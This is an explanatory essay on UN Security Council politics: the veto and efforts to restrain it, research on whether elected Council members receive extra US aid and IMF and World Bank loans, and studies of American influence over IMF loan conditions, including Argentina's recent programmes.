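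The General Assembly has worked around deadlocks over the Secretary-General before. In 1950 the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in office in 1961, the Assembly appointed U Thant acting Secretary-General as part of a compromise with the Soviet Union.

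### Does the Council need the veto?

Defenders of the veto argue that great powers would not stay in an organization that could order sanctions or war against them. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gives this argument some support. In 1933 its Assembly adopted a report condemning Japan's occupation of Manchuria, with only Japan voting against. Japan then left the League and kept Manchuria. All five permanent members of the Security Council are still in the UN after eight decades, although nobody can know how many would have left without the veto.

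The Korean War shows the danger of acting against a great power's ally. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in 1950, so it could not veto a resolution recommending military help for South Korea. Within months, forces fighting under the UN flag were at war with troops from the Beijing government, which did not yet hold China's seat. A Soviet veto would have kept the UN out of that war, but it would also have denied South Korea the Council's support against an invasion.

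The argument works best for drafts directed at a permanent member. It is less convincing for drafts directed at allies, and many of the vetoes since 1970 protected South Africa, Israel or Syria. China tried to apply the argument to such a case when defending its Hormuz veto. Its ambassador told the General Assembly that the veto had helped prevent escalation and made room for a temporary ceasefire. A ceasefire did follow, but Pakistan brokered it, and the vetoed text no longer authorized force. The United States and Israel had also attacked Iran in February, and although a veto can deny a war the Council's approval, it can't stop a permanent member from fighting without it.

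Critics object that the veto protects its five holders and their client states from enforcement. Four of the five have vetoed draft resolutions about their own military action: the Soviet Union over Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, Britain and France over Suez in 1956, the United States over Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and Russia over Ukraine. But even without a veto, the Council would have struggled to enforce anything against a nuclear power. The veto probably matters more for client states, because sanctions on apartheid South Africa or Syria were practical, and a few governments' vetoes prevented or delayed them.

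Vetoes now also protect states from monitoring. In March 2024 a Russian veto blocked renewal of the panel of experts that tracked sanctions on North Korea, and the September 2026 veto did the same to the panel for Iran. The sanctions can stay in force, but the Council loses its own source of evidence about who is breaking them.

### Attempts at restraint

The Charter limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but this rule has had little effect in these cases. Russia voted on all four Ukraine drafts. A draft that condemns an invasion or orders a withdrawal can fall outside the rule's wording, and no court routinely reviews a member's decision to vote.

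In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct with a similar promise. France and Britain support the code, but China, Russia and the United States do not. Neither France nor Britain has cast a veto since December 1989, so there is no sign that the promise has changed a vote.

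In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a rule, proposed by Liechtenstein, that it must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate cannot override the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) points out. It leads to a purely factual report, without recommendations, and the Assembly had used the procedure 15 times by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. (The rule makes an exception when the Assembly is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject.)

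The rule's supporters hoped that having to explain a veto in public would discourage its use, but there has been no visible drop in vetoes. Permanent members vetoed at least 20 drafts in the four and a half years after the rule took effect, compared with 14 in the four and a half years before. The rule may still have prevented some vetoes, since the later period included wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The debates may also do less political damage to the vetoing state than the sponsors hoped. In November 2026, Russia used the debate on its Western Sahara veto to present itself as the defender of the Sahrawi people and to blame the West for the end of the UN mission, while the European Union expressed regret, according to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026).

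Gaston argues that the Assembly should go further and use its own powers to continue functions such as ceasefire monitoring after a veto. It could pay for observers and send them wherever the host government agrees, but unlike the Council, it could not impose sanctions or force a government to accept the observers.

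## Do countries get more money while they sit on the Security Council?

A veto can block a resolution, but adopting one takes the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, even when all the permanent members agree. A government that is short of votes may try to buy some with aid or loans. Because the elected seats rotate, researchers can test this by comparing what a country receives from donors while it is on the Council with what it receives before and after.

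Another test uses the timing of crises, which governments cannot predict when they start campaigning for a seat years ahead. Angola and Cameroon happened to be members in early 2003, when the United States wanted the Council's backing for an invasion of Iraq. If donors pay for votes, members should receive more money in years like that than in quiet ones.

### Aid from the United States and the UN

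*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) was the first statistical study of the question. Kuziemko and Werker added up American economic and military aid to each developing country in every year from 1946 to 2001, a total of 5,425 country-years. They did the same for development aid from UN agencies from 1960. Countries held an elected seat in about 6 percent of these country-years.

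A simple comparison of members with non-members suggests that a seat more than quadruples American aid, an estimate Kuziemko and Werker called implausible. They instead used country fixed effects and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. Their outcome was the logarithm of aid, so their estimate of 0.466 means that a seat multiplies American aid by e^0.466, or 1.59, which is the 59 percent rise the study is known for. The same method gives an 8 percent rise in UN aid.

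Both estimates are imprecise. The 59 percent estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to about 150 percent. The 8 percent estimate is smaller than its standard error, so it is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Members' aid rises more in years when the Council is busy. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest years, members received no extra American aid. In the busiest, their American aid rose by almost 170 percent and their UN aid by 53 percent. The pattern held when Kuziemko and Werker replaced the article count with a list of major crises, such as the Korean War, Suez and the 1991 Gulf War.

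The 170 percent figure depends heavily on how the study treated years without aid. Because zero has no logarithm, the study counted those years as one dollar of aid, which makes a move from no aid to a small grant look like an enormous increase. In a check that dropped those years, the rise in the busiest years shrank to about 40 percent but remained statistically significant. The same check showed members receiving about 40 percent less than usual in quiet years, which vote buying does not explain. The busy-year effect is real in these data, but 40 percent is the safer estimate of its size.

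The next table shows aid through a country's term, relative to the same country's aid in other years. The percentages are converted from the study's estimates.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Election year | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
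| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

UN aid lags American aid, probably because the UN figures record money paid out and the American figures record money promised. Few of the individual estimates are precise, and only the second-year rise in American aid is significant at the 1 percent level. But American aid is clearly higher in the election year and the two years of service than in the three years on either side. The same difference for UN aid is just short of significant at the 10 percent level.

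The rise in the election year is hard to interpret because the General Assembly voted only about three months before the term began, so some of that year's money may have gone out before the country had won. Candidates often declare long before the vote, so donors could have paid in advance, but the same rise would appear if a government was already improving its relations with Washington.

On average, a seat brought about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In the busiest years it brought $45 million and $8 million.

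UN aid also rises for Security Council members, which is surprising because the Council doesn't control the budgets of UN aid agencies. Kuziemko and Werker looked separately at the five agencies that gave the most. Only UNICEF, the children's agency, showed a clear effect, with aid to members 63 percent higher in the busiest years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been an American. The UN Development Programme, which Americans ran until 2000, showed a smaller rise that could be chance. Kuziemko and Werker concluded that the US government was probably using UNICEF as a tool of foreign policy, but that this didn't prove misuse of other donors' money, since governments can earmark their own contributions for particular projects.

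This is the weakest part of the study. Of fifteen estimates, for five agencies in three kinds of year, only the one for UNICEF was significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one. There was an independent reason to suspect UNICEF, which makes the result more credible, but it needs confirmation.

Writers sometimes cite higher figures from a 2004 draft of the same study, in which Kuziemko and Werker reported rises of 77 percent in American economic aid and 42 percent in UN aid. Those figures are for a year when press coverage of the Council was well above average, whereas the published article's 59 and 8 percent are averages over all years. In the draft, Kuziemko and Werker also found that German aid followed the American pattern, but they found no sign that France, Britain or Japan rewarded elected members.

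### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

A government can also reward a Council member through an international lender such as the IMF. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) uses data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 to test whether a country was more likely to be under an IMF programme in a year when it held an elected seat.

Countries without a Security Council seat were under an IMF programme 28 percent of the time, and countries with one 34 percent of the time. The gap was more than 10 percentage points among low- and middle-income countries, the only ones likely to want an IMF loan. Giving each country its own baseline reduced the overall gap from 6 points to 4.2, which was still statistically significant. The gap also remained after controlling for debt, investment, income and past borrowing in many combinations. In an earlier draft, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland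 (2006) put the effect at about 20 percent, a rise in the probability of a programme from 0.47 to 0.58. That larger estimate comes from a smaller sample of countries with fuller economic data, which borrowed far more often than average.

The effect appeared where vote trading was most plausible. During the Cold War, it held for non-aligned countries but not for members of NATO or the Warsaw Pact, whose alliances had largely settled their votes. There was no effect in the Middle East and North Africa. The proposed explanation is that votes involving Israel were too costly to buy.

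Some predictions failed. A seat did not increase the size of a loan once a country had a programme, and dictatorships and governments close to the United States gained no more than others. Nor was the effect larger in years when the Council was in the news, although that was the strongest result in the research on American aid. This counts against a simple story in which the major shareholders use IMF money to buy particular votes. The paper instead suggests a looser exchange, in which the major shareholders help a new member get a loan early in its term so that it owes them a favour if an important vote comes up.

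An IMF loan suits this purpose because the Fund pays it in instalments and can withhold the next one if the borrower misses its targets. The study also found that Council members had fewer conditions attached to their programmes, and the published version (2009) repeats this finding in its abstract. The evidence is thin. The 2006 draft relied on 206 letters of intent, the documents in which borrowers list their promised reforms, from only 38 countries between 1997 and 2003.

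The paper also includes individual cases. Tanzania signed its first IMF arrangement in August 1975, the year it joined the Council. The conditions were notably weak, and Tanzania voted with the United States, Japan, Britain and France on every resolution the Council passed that year. In 1976 it supported several resolutions on which the United States abstained, including one condemning South Africa's aggression against Angola, and the Fund never paid out the 1975 loan. An IMF spokesman told the *Washington Post* in 2006 that the oil crisis largely explained the lending to Tanzania, and called the paper's evidence anecdotal and circumstantial. The oil crisis is a reasonable explanation for Tanzania's loan, but it cannot explain a pattern spread over half a century.

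The same researchers linked a Council seat to more World Bank projects. The best figures on the amounts come from a later study, *Bilateral or Multilateral* by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, which covers 1960 to 2015. World Bank lending commitments to a country rose by about 30 percent while it held a seat, an estimate significant at the 1 percent level.

### Money matched to votes

None of this research looked at how members voted. If donors are buying votes, money should go to governments that vote the way the donors want. Dreher, Lang and colleagues recorded 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposals between 1946 and 2015, including vetoed drafts and drafts that failed for lack of support. They separated elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a given year from those that differed at least once. The table shows the estimated change in money received, compared with countries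 not on the Council.

| Elected members | US aid | IMF loans | World Bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +18% | +7% | +30% |
| Sided with the US on every vote that year | +42% | +51% | +51% |
| Differed from the US at least once | +1% | −20% | +16% |

Members that always sided with Washington had statistically significant gains from all three sources, while none of the estimates for members that broke ranks differs reliably from zero. The difference between the two groups is convincing for American aid and the IMF. For the World Bank it could be chance, so the claim that opponents get nothing is less secure there. The percentages are approximate because they come from logarithms of each amount plus one million. Adding one million keeps the many years without a loan in the sample, but the choice of unit affects the result. The 51 percent increase for the IMF combines more frequent loans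 with larger ones.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues then asked why a government with its own aid budget would go through the IMF or the World Bank. Their answer develops the economist Roland Vaubel's 1986 idea that governments use international organizations for their "dirty work". Aid to a friendly country rarely causes trouble at home, but the opposition can easily attack aid to an unfriendly one, and members of the US Congress receive an annual report on how often each country votes with the United States in the General Assembly. A loan from the IMF or the World Bank is harder to trace to a decision in Washington, and it costs the United States less because other members help fund it. But the method depends on the lender's reputation for neutrality, which a government will destroy if it uses the method too often.

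This theory predicts that friends will receive American aid and less friendly states will receive loans, and the data broadly fit it. Among loyal voters, countries that had recently received American aid received more of it but no significant increase in loans. Countries that had received none saw IMF lending rise by more than 200 percent and World Bank lending by more than 150 percent, with no increase in American aid. The second group is small, because the United States gave aid in about four out of five of the country-years studied, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction. Measuring friendship by votes in the General Assembly gives the same division.

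The study also covers the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where it has less power than in the IMF. Countries that sided with the United States on the Council got no extra money from either bank. This is among the best evidence in the study, because if those countries had simply been better borrowers, these banks should have lent them more too.

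The individual cases fit less neatly. Bangladesh, which is classed as less friendly, lost American aid in 1979 while on the Council, but its IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. Ecuador's World Bank money jumped from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, the year before its 1991–92 term began. Tanzania, the leading example of IMF favouritism in the earlier work, is classed here as a friend that received American aid, which rose from $38 million to $116 million, and its IMF loan is now treated as too small to matter. Because Tanzania can be used to illustrate either channel, it is weak evidence of which one Washington prefers.

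The published article also differs from a 2018 draft, in which Dreher, Lang and colleagues based their main test on American aid and IMF loans and treated the World Bank as an extra check. The article gives all three equal weight. The draft reported similar vote-matching results for France and Britain but not for China or Russia, while the article concentrates on the United States. The article's language is also more careful. It refers to incentives for support, while the draft described Council votes as being for sale.

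If these estimates are right, they are better evidence of capture at the IMF and the World Bank than at the Council. The two lenders exist to help countries with payment difficulties and development, and a borrower's vote on Iraq has no bearing on either. Nobody has shown how many Council votes the money changed. Kuziemko and Werker thought nobody could, because researchers can't observe how a country would have voted without the aid.

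### Why pay for votes that are rarely decisive?

An elected member seldom decides anything alone, and some scholars concluded from its tiny score on the Shapley-Shubik index that its vote was not worth buying. The record of votes points the same way. Of the 2,530 proposals in the Dreher and Lang data, only 41 failed because too few members supported them. (Sponsors who know they lack the votes usually hold a draft back, so the true number of failures is higher.)

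One reason to pay for extra votes is insurance. A government with exactly nine votes loses if one supporter changes its mind, so it may want to secure a few more when they are cheap. But insurance doesn't explain why a sponsor with twelve votes would want fifteen. Most researchers in this field think the main reason is legitimacy. A resolution supported by governments from every region persuades people who distrust the great power behind it. Elected members' votes help because those members can represent the rest of the world in a way that Britain and France cannot.

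Much of the audience for a Security Council vote is in the United States. Research cited by Dreher, Lang and colleagues found that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. Chapman and Reiter (2004), quoted by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, found that the Council's support adds as many as nine points to a president's approval rating in a crisis, and that no other international body had a similar effect. The Council's backing can also make Congress easier to persuade. On this account, votes beyond those needed to pass a resolution are worth paying for, even though they do not change the legal result.

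The best illustration is the 2003 campaign over Iraq, when the United States sought the votes of Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan and needed five of the six to reach nine. It kept trying even though it expected France to veto the resolution. A majority in favour would still have let Washington claim that only a veto had blocked it. The sponsors never put the draft to a vote. Offers of aid evidently have limited influence on a government whose own voters are paying attention.

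Punishing a country for its vote can be as useful as rewarding it. When Yemen voted against authorizing force against Iraq in 1990, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, sent Yemen's ambassador a note calling it "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States cut off its $70 million in aid to Yemen, which then got no IMF programme for six years. The resolution passed despite Yemen's vote, but the other elected members could see what the vote had cost Yemen.

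The legitimacy account has some tension in it, because votes would persuade nobody if everyone knew they had been bought. Buyers and sellers therefore both have a reason for secrecy, which helps to explain the use of the IMF and the World Bank. Secrecy also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers find less evidence when the payments are better hidden.

### Other explanations

Poor countries probably don't get more money on the Council just because the seat draws donors' attention to their needs. Those needs would remain after the term ended, but the money largely disappears. Attention also doesn't explain why non-aligned countries gained IMF programmes during the Cold War while members of the alliances did not, or why members that voted against the United States gained so little, since all of them were equally visible.

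The selection of members is a more serious problem, because whatever wins a government its seat may also attract lenders. But American aid stays flat in the year before election and falls after the term ends, which counts against this. Dreher, Gould and colleagues (2014), in *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council*, also concluded that because countries take turns, when they get a seat is largely independent of their circumstances, though they advised controlling for population and income. Dreher and Vreeland (2008), cited by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, found that contributions to peacekeeping and to the UN budget helped to predict membership, while debt, reserves and earlier IMF borrowing did not.

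How members vote is less random than when they serve, so studies that match money to votes have more trouble showing that one caused the other. A finance ministry that badly needs an IMF loan may tell its diplomats to avoid offending the United States, without any offer from Washington. The loan and the loyal votes would then appear together even though nobody had bought the votes. Dreher, Lang and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing countries with similar voting records in the General Assembly, but acknowledged that they could not eliminate it. The distinction may matter little for the IMF's independence, since a borrower that votes cautiously because it believes Washington controls the loan is still responding to Washington's power over the Fund.

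Recipients may also ask for the money themselves. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, used his international standing and his country's seat to press the IMF for loans on easy terms. Statistics on who received money cannot show who proposed the deal. Access alone was not enough, though, because members that broke with the United States had the same access and received no reliable increase.

Later work supports the basic finding, but its details are less certain. An early re-test by Tamura and Kunieda (2005) reached the same conclusions about American aid with different methods, and several other teams have since found that countries receive more money while they are members. But in the more recent data of Dreher, Lang and colleagues, membership by itself raised American aid by only 18 percent, compared with 59 percent in the original study, and had no detectable effect on IMF lending. Their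 measure of American aid, unlike the original, left out military assistance, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The effect on American aid was stronger in the 1960s and weaker in the 2000s. This suggests that donors reward some members in some years, which an average over all members hides.

The extra money may do little for people in the countries that receive it. In their 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker found the largest gains in small and non-democratic states, whose leaders can take a payment without answering to voters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010) that elected members afterwards grew more slowly and became less democratic than comparable countries that had not served. Kuziemko and Werker suggested that foreign aid in general has a disappointing record because donors who give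 money to win votes have less reason to care how the recipient spends it.

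## Do friends of the United States get easier terms from the IMF and World Bank?

A temporary Security Council seat lasts two years, but many countries matter to the United States for much longer, as military allies, trading partners or borrowers from American banks. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have tested whether the IMF and the World Bank treat such countries more leniently. There is fairly good evidence that friendly countries face fewer loan conditions and, at least in Africa, received lighter penalties for breaking them. The evidence that they get more or larger loans is much weaker.

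### How an IMF loan is made

When a government requests a loan, the Fund sends a mission of economists to examine the country's accounts and negotiate a programme of policy changes. The mission works from a confidential brief that limits what it can concede. The government then lists its promises in a letter of intent, and the Managing Director submits the programme to the Executive Board. The directors can approve or reject it but cannot amend it, because the government has already agreed to the terms. They almost always approve unanimously.

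The Fund pays in instalments and usually reviews progress every quarter. Some conditions are prior actions, which a government must complete before the first payment. Others are performance criteria, mostly numerical limits such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. A government that misses one cannot draw its next instalment unless the board grants a waiver. Structural benchmarks are reforms such as a privatization or a new banking law, and missing one counts against the borrower but does not automatically stop payments. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, counted 22,810 quarterly conditions in the Fund's records for 1992 to 2008, about two-thirds of them performance criteria. They found that Security Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions, which is better evidence than the small sample in their earlier work.

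By the time the IMF's directors meet, little is left to decide. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone, 2008) argues that American influence comes earlier. Apart from the borrower's own representative, directors take no part in negotiating missions. They don't see the negotiators' brief or progress reports on the talks. They told Stone that they never ask for them, because a director who knew the staff's bottom line might reveal it to the borrower.

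Stone argues that these rules, which appear to protect against interference, help the United States because it has other ways to get information. The American director routinely interviewed mission chiefs before and after visits to Latin America. Senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The Fund is also based in Washington, and no other member has as many officials to follow its work. Other governments usually leave oversight of the Fund to the United States, much as small shareholders leave oversight of a company to one active investor.

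The staff may also adjust a programme without any request. Dreher and Jensen point out in *Independent Actor or Agent* that the staff know roughly how the board would vote and may write a programme to suit it. A borrower with American support can also bargain harder, because it knows that the Fund will find it difficult to refuse the loan. In both cases the United States gets a softer programme for its friend, and there is no record of pressure for researchers to find.

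### Measuring friendship

Researchers cannot observe how much Washington cares about a borrower, so they use substitutes, most commonly voting in the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions don't bind governments, so a government can usually vote as it likes. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, regard this as a weakness, because a vote that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of a commitment to the United States. Two governments can also vote alike without either mattering much to the other. Egypt and Pakistan have been important to Washington for reasons that their votes do not capture.

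The voting record is also hard to compare across years because the agenda changes, so a country's agreement with the United States can rise or fall when neither has changed its views. Newer studies allow for this by estimating each country's position on a scale, its "ideal point". But these estimates don't show why countries vote as they do. According to *Models of IMF lending*, the political scientist Erica Gould objected that countries moving toward the American position may be reforming or becoming more democratic, which could be why they get loans. Some governments also vote with the United States because they fear losing its aid.

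American aid is a better measure of how much Washington cares, because it costs money. But donors often give aid to poor countries, and poverty may itself affect the conditions the Fund thinks necessary. Aid also misses governments that Washington wants to help but cannot openly pay, and the research on Security Council votes suggested that the IMF may be most useful for helping those governments.

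Researchers use trade and bank lending to measure American economic interests in a country. If American banks have lent heavily to a country, they and their government have an interest in its rescue. But the Fund also has a legitimate reason to lend there, since a default could damage banks elsewhere and spread the crisis. Several studies report that such countries receive larger loans, but this could reflect a favour to American banks or the Fund doing its job.

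### The early tests

*The High Politics of IMF Lending* (Thacker 1999), the first systematic test, used General Assembly votes and data on developing countries between 1985 and 1994. Thacker found that governments whose voting moved toward the United States were more likely to get an IMF loan. This movement mattered more than a long record of agreement, which suggests a reward for changing sides rather than for loyalty. Gould's objection applies most strongly to this finding, because a government that changes its foreign policy often changes its economic policy at the same time.

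Dreher and Jensen tested the terms of loans rather than access to them. They counted the conditions in 206 letters of intent from 38 countries, the same letters used in the early work on Security Council members. Their regressions controlled for lasting differences between countries and for economic conditions such as inflationary money growth. A country that always voted with the United States had about three fewer conditions than if it had never done so. The average was more than 22.

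That is a small effect, since no government moves from never agreeing with the United States to always agreeing. On the same estimate, a ten-point rise in agreement, a large change for most countries, removes less than a third of one condition. The effect was confined to structural benchmarks, the conditions that the Fund enforces least strictly. The number of performance criteria did not vary with voting, although Dreher and Jensen could not measure whether friends received easier numerical targets. A deficit limit of 5 percent and one of 2 percent each count as a single condition, so a study that counts conditions can miss a large favour.

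Dreher and Jensen expected the United States to help friendly governments most before elections, when spending cuts are especially unwelcome. They found that programmes signed in the six months before an election had more conditions, but the increase was smaller for countries that voted with the United States. Economic need does not easily explain this pattern, though the result comes from few elections and depends on how the regression is set up.

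How the IMF punishes a borrower that breaks its promises may matter more than how soft its terms are at the start. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. He measured their influence by American aid, UN voting and membership in organizations that link former colonies to France or Britain. The Fund suspended the programmes of countries with influential patrons more often, but for shorter periods, probably because governments that expect a brief punishment have less reason to keep their promises. Stone concluded that donor governments had undermined the Fund's bargain of loans for reform, and that this helped to explain its poor results in Africa.

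The African study also gives the clearest evidence of influence by countries other than the United States. France and Britain intervened for some former colonies, as IMF officials later confirmed to Stone in interviews. Elsewhere, he reported, Washington rebuffed other rich countries that tried to do the same, including Japan in Indonesia and South Korea.

### Stone's theory and its test

In Stone's theory, the Fund's staff run ordinary cases, and the other members accept temporary American control in exceptional ones. Ordinarily, the large shareholders all want borrowers to control their deficits and open their markets. The Fund recruits economists who share those aims, so governments can leave decisions to the staff. But the United States sometimes cares more about its short-term interests in a particular country than about sound economic policy. The IMF is useful in those cases because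 it can raise more money than the American aid agency, raise it faster, and lend without a vote in the US Congress.

Because intervention weakens the Fund's threat to stop paying, Stone expected the United States to intervene only for important countries in urgent need. He also expected intervention to reduce conditions rather than add them, since its purpose is to do a friend a favour. He argued that borrowers save their influence for times when they are about to run out of foreign currency, because a government with other sources of money has no reason to use up goodwill in Washington to remove a few conditions.

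To test this, Stone used the IMF's database of conditions for 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. He counted the policy areas that the conditions covered, out of nineteen that included domestic credit, foreign debt and banking, rather than the individual conditions. A typical programme covered six areas at a given review.

Stone first estimated which countries got programmes. When a country has no programme, researchers cannot see whether the government never asked or the Fund refused, so he estimated both decisions together. To separate them, he assumed that some factors affected only one decision. For example, he assumed that the timing of elections affected only the government's wish to borrow, and that American aid affected only the Fund's willingness to lend.

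Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have an IMF programme approved. Aid from other rich countries and General Assembly voting had no detectable effect. The result for American aid is only just significant at the 5 percent level. It also depends on the assumption that aid does not make a government more willing to apply, which is doubtful because American officials could encourage a friendly government to do so.

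The results on conditions support the theory more strongly. Stone measured a borrower's vulnerability by its dependence on trade, the cost of servicing its debt, and the share of its debt that fell due within a year. Among vulnerable countries with capable governments, those with one standard deviation more American aid had conditions in a third fewer policy areas. Among borrowers less vulnerable than average, aid did not reduce conditions, and for some it went with more. Among countries without American aid, vulnerability made no difference to conditions.

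A hidden difference between friends and other countries does not easily explain this whole pattern. For example, if aid recipients needed fewer conditions because their finance ministries were more competent, they should have received fewer in good times as well as bad.

Danger to other economies might explain the easier terms better than friendship with the United States does. The Fund might settle quickly with a country whose collapse would spread, and such countries might also receive more American aid. But Stone found that neither a country's population nor its IMF quota, which roughly tracks the size of its economy, affected its conditions. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a small economy with large foreign debts can still threaten its neighbours' banks.

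### The staff's interests and the other large shareholders

Other scholars blame IMF staff for excessive conditions. Drawing heavily on Vaubel, they argue that more programmes and more conditions give staff more influence and better careers. The growth of conditions makes this plausible. The average programme had about three structural conditions in 1987 and nine in 1999, according to IMF figures that Dreher and Jensen cite. Ukraine's 1998 programme contained 227 prior actions and performance criteria.

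Stone found that countries keen to borrow accepted conditions in fewer areas than reluctant ones. If IMF staff had wanted as many conditions as possible, they should have demanded the most from the keen borrowers, who had the least choice. Democracies and governments with many coalition partners also received narrower programmes, apparently because the Fund made allowances for domestic opposition. Dreher and Jensen found more conditions for countries with a smaller national income and attributed this to weak bargaining power. Stone also found broader programmes in poor countries, but he thought the staff believed these countries needed more reform.

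Stone's test is persuasive on how the staff treat one borrower compared with another, but less so on why conditions grew for everyone. In his data, programmes became about 2 percent broader each year after allowing for borrowers' circumstances. Ambitious staff could account for some of that growth, and so could the problems of the 1990s, when the Fund lent to former communist states and to Asian countries with failing banks.

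Mark Copelovitch offered a third explanation in *Master or Servant?* (2010). He treated the five largest shareholders of the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) as jointly controlling the Fund, rather than one dominant government. He studied 197 loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003 and argued that their size and conditions depended on how far the five governments' interests, including those of their banks, diverged. When the governments disagree, they may trade favours, block one another or leave the staff more freedom.

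This account fits the formal rules better, because a loan needs half the votes. In 1989 Britain and Germany opposed an increase in Mexico's IMF loan, and the Fund postponed it despite strong American support. The account also points to a problem with the earlier statistics. From 1983 to 2003, how often borrowers voted with one of the five governments correlated closely with how often they voted with another, at 0.75 to 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). Friends of the United States were usually friends of Germany and Japan too, so a study that measured only closeness to the United States could mistake the governments' joint influence for American control.

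Copelovitch and Powers then repeated the tests with newer data, mostly from 1974 to 2014. Besides General Assembly votes, they measured closeness by how similar two countries' treaties were and which international organizations both had joined. They argued that these choices are more revealing than votes because they commit a government for years. The table shows what happened when a country moved one standard deviation further from the United States. If Washington favours its friends, more distant countries should get fewer programmes, smaller loans and more conditions.

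| Measure of distance from the US | Chance of a new programme | Size of the loan | Weighted number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly votes | 3 points lower | No reliable change | 10 more |
| Treaties | 6 points higher | About 60% larger | 10 more |
| Membership of international organizations | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Membership of organizations with powers of enforcement | No reliable change | No reliable change | 26 more |

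The evidence here gives little support to the belief that friends of the United States get more and larger loans. Of the four measures of distance from the United States, only General Assembly votes gave the expected result for new programmes, and that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The treaty measure gave the opposite result. The evidence on conditions is stronger, since three of the four measures linked distance from the United States to more conditions. But on two of those three, average distance from all five large shareholders gave nearly the same result. General Assembly votes were the only measure on which distance from the United States mattered and distance from the group did not.

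These tests seriously challenge the idea that the Fund generally lends to please Washington, but they are weaker evidence against Stone's argument. He predicted favours only for important countries in trouble, and an average over forty years of mostly ordinary loans would hide them. Copelovitch and Powers did not test whether the American effect grows when a borrower is vulnerable. Their new measures, treaties and memberships, also change slowly, which leaves little variation for a method that compares each country with itself over time. A country can also share many treaties with the United States without being important to it. Canada and Norway do not need IMF loans, and Pakistan's importance to Washington has never depended on its treaties.

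In the draft paper *Lobbying for Conditionality*, Park and Stone dispute the view that several shareholders govern the IMF together. They argue that the United States has a kind of access to the staff that other governments lack. They say it determined the size and main terms of loans to Mexico in 1995, South Korea in 1997 and Argentina in 2000 and 2001, despite doubts among other leading members. After each case, directors demanded reforms because they felt they had not been properly consulted. But Park and Stone accept that American power is much weaker when the board sets general policies, where decisions closely follow the formal voting rules.

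The Greek debt crisis complicates both accounts. The Obama administration at first held back, partly because European banks had the most to lose, and Germany took the lead behind the scenes. In 2015 the IMF refused to join a third rescue unless European governments reduced Greece's debt. Park and Stone argue that it could defy several of its largest members only because the United States supported it. American influence can therefore protect the IMF staff's judgement as well as override it.

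Park and Stone also used disclosure records to study what American financial companies lobbied about. When companies lobbied narrowly on banking, later IMF programmes contained more financial conditions, such as reforms that open a country's banks to foreign buyers. When the same companies lobbied widely, as they do when a crisis threatens their loans, programmes contained fewer conditions. This result is preliminary, and companies may lobby more because they already expect a programme. But it suggests amending Stone's theory, in which American pressure always softens terms. According to Stone's earlier work, Washington insisted on intrusive financial conditions for Indonesia and South Korea in 1997 over the objections of other directors.

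### Argentina and Ukraine

In 2018 the IMF approved a loan to Argentina that grew to about $57 billion, the largest in its history. Foreign lenders had lost confidence in Mauricio Macri's government, the peso was falling, and a drought had cut exports. There was a clear case for helping, but a weaker one for lending so much. The Fund's staff judged Argentina's debt sustainable "but not with high probability", and the plan depended on private lenders returning, which they did not. By the time Macri lost the 2019 election, the Fund had paid out about $44 billion. In its own evaluation in 2021, it concluded that the programme had not met its objectives.

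President Trump had publicly supported Macri and his talks with the Fund, so the case looks like one of Stone's exceptions. The Fund's later treatment of Argentina is harder to interpret. In 2022 it refinanced the debt for a left-wing government with no special claim on American favour. By then the Fund itself needed a new agreement, because an unpaid loan of that size would have damaged its finances.

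The programme of April 2025 had a stronger economic case. Under President Javier Milei, Argentina had balanced its budget for the first time in more than a decade, and annual inflation had fallen from 211 percent at the end of 2023 to 118 percent a year later. But Argentina already owed the Fund more than $40 billion and had very few reserves of its own. The board approved $20 billion over four years, with $12 billion available immediately. Argentina soon missed its target for reserves, and in July the board granted a waiver and released about $2 billion more.

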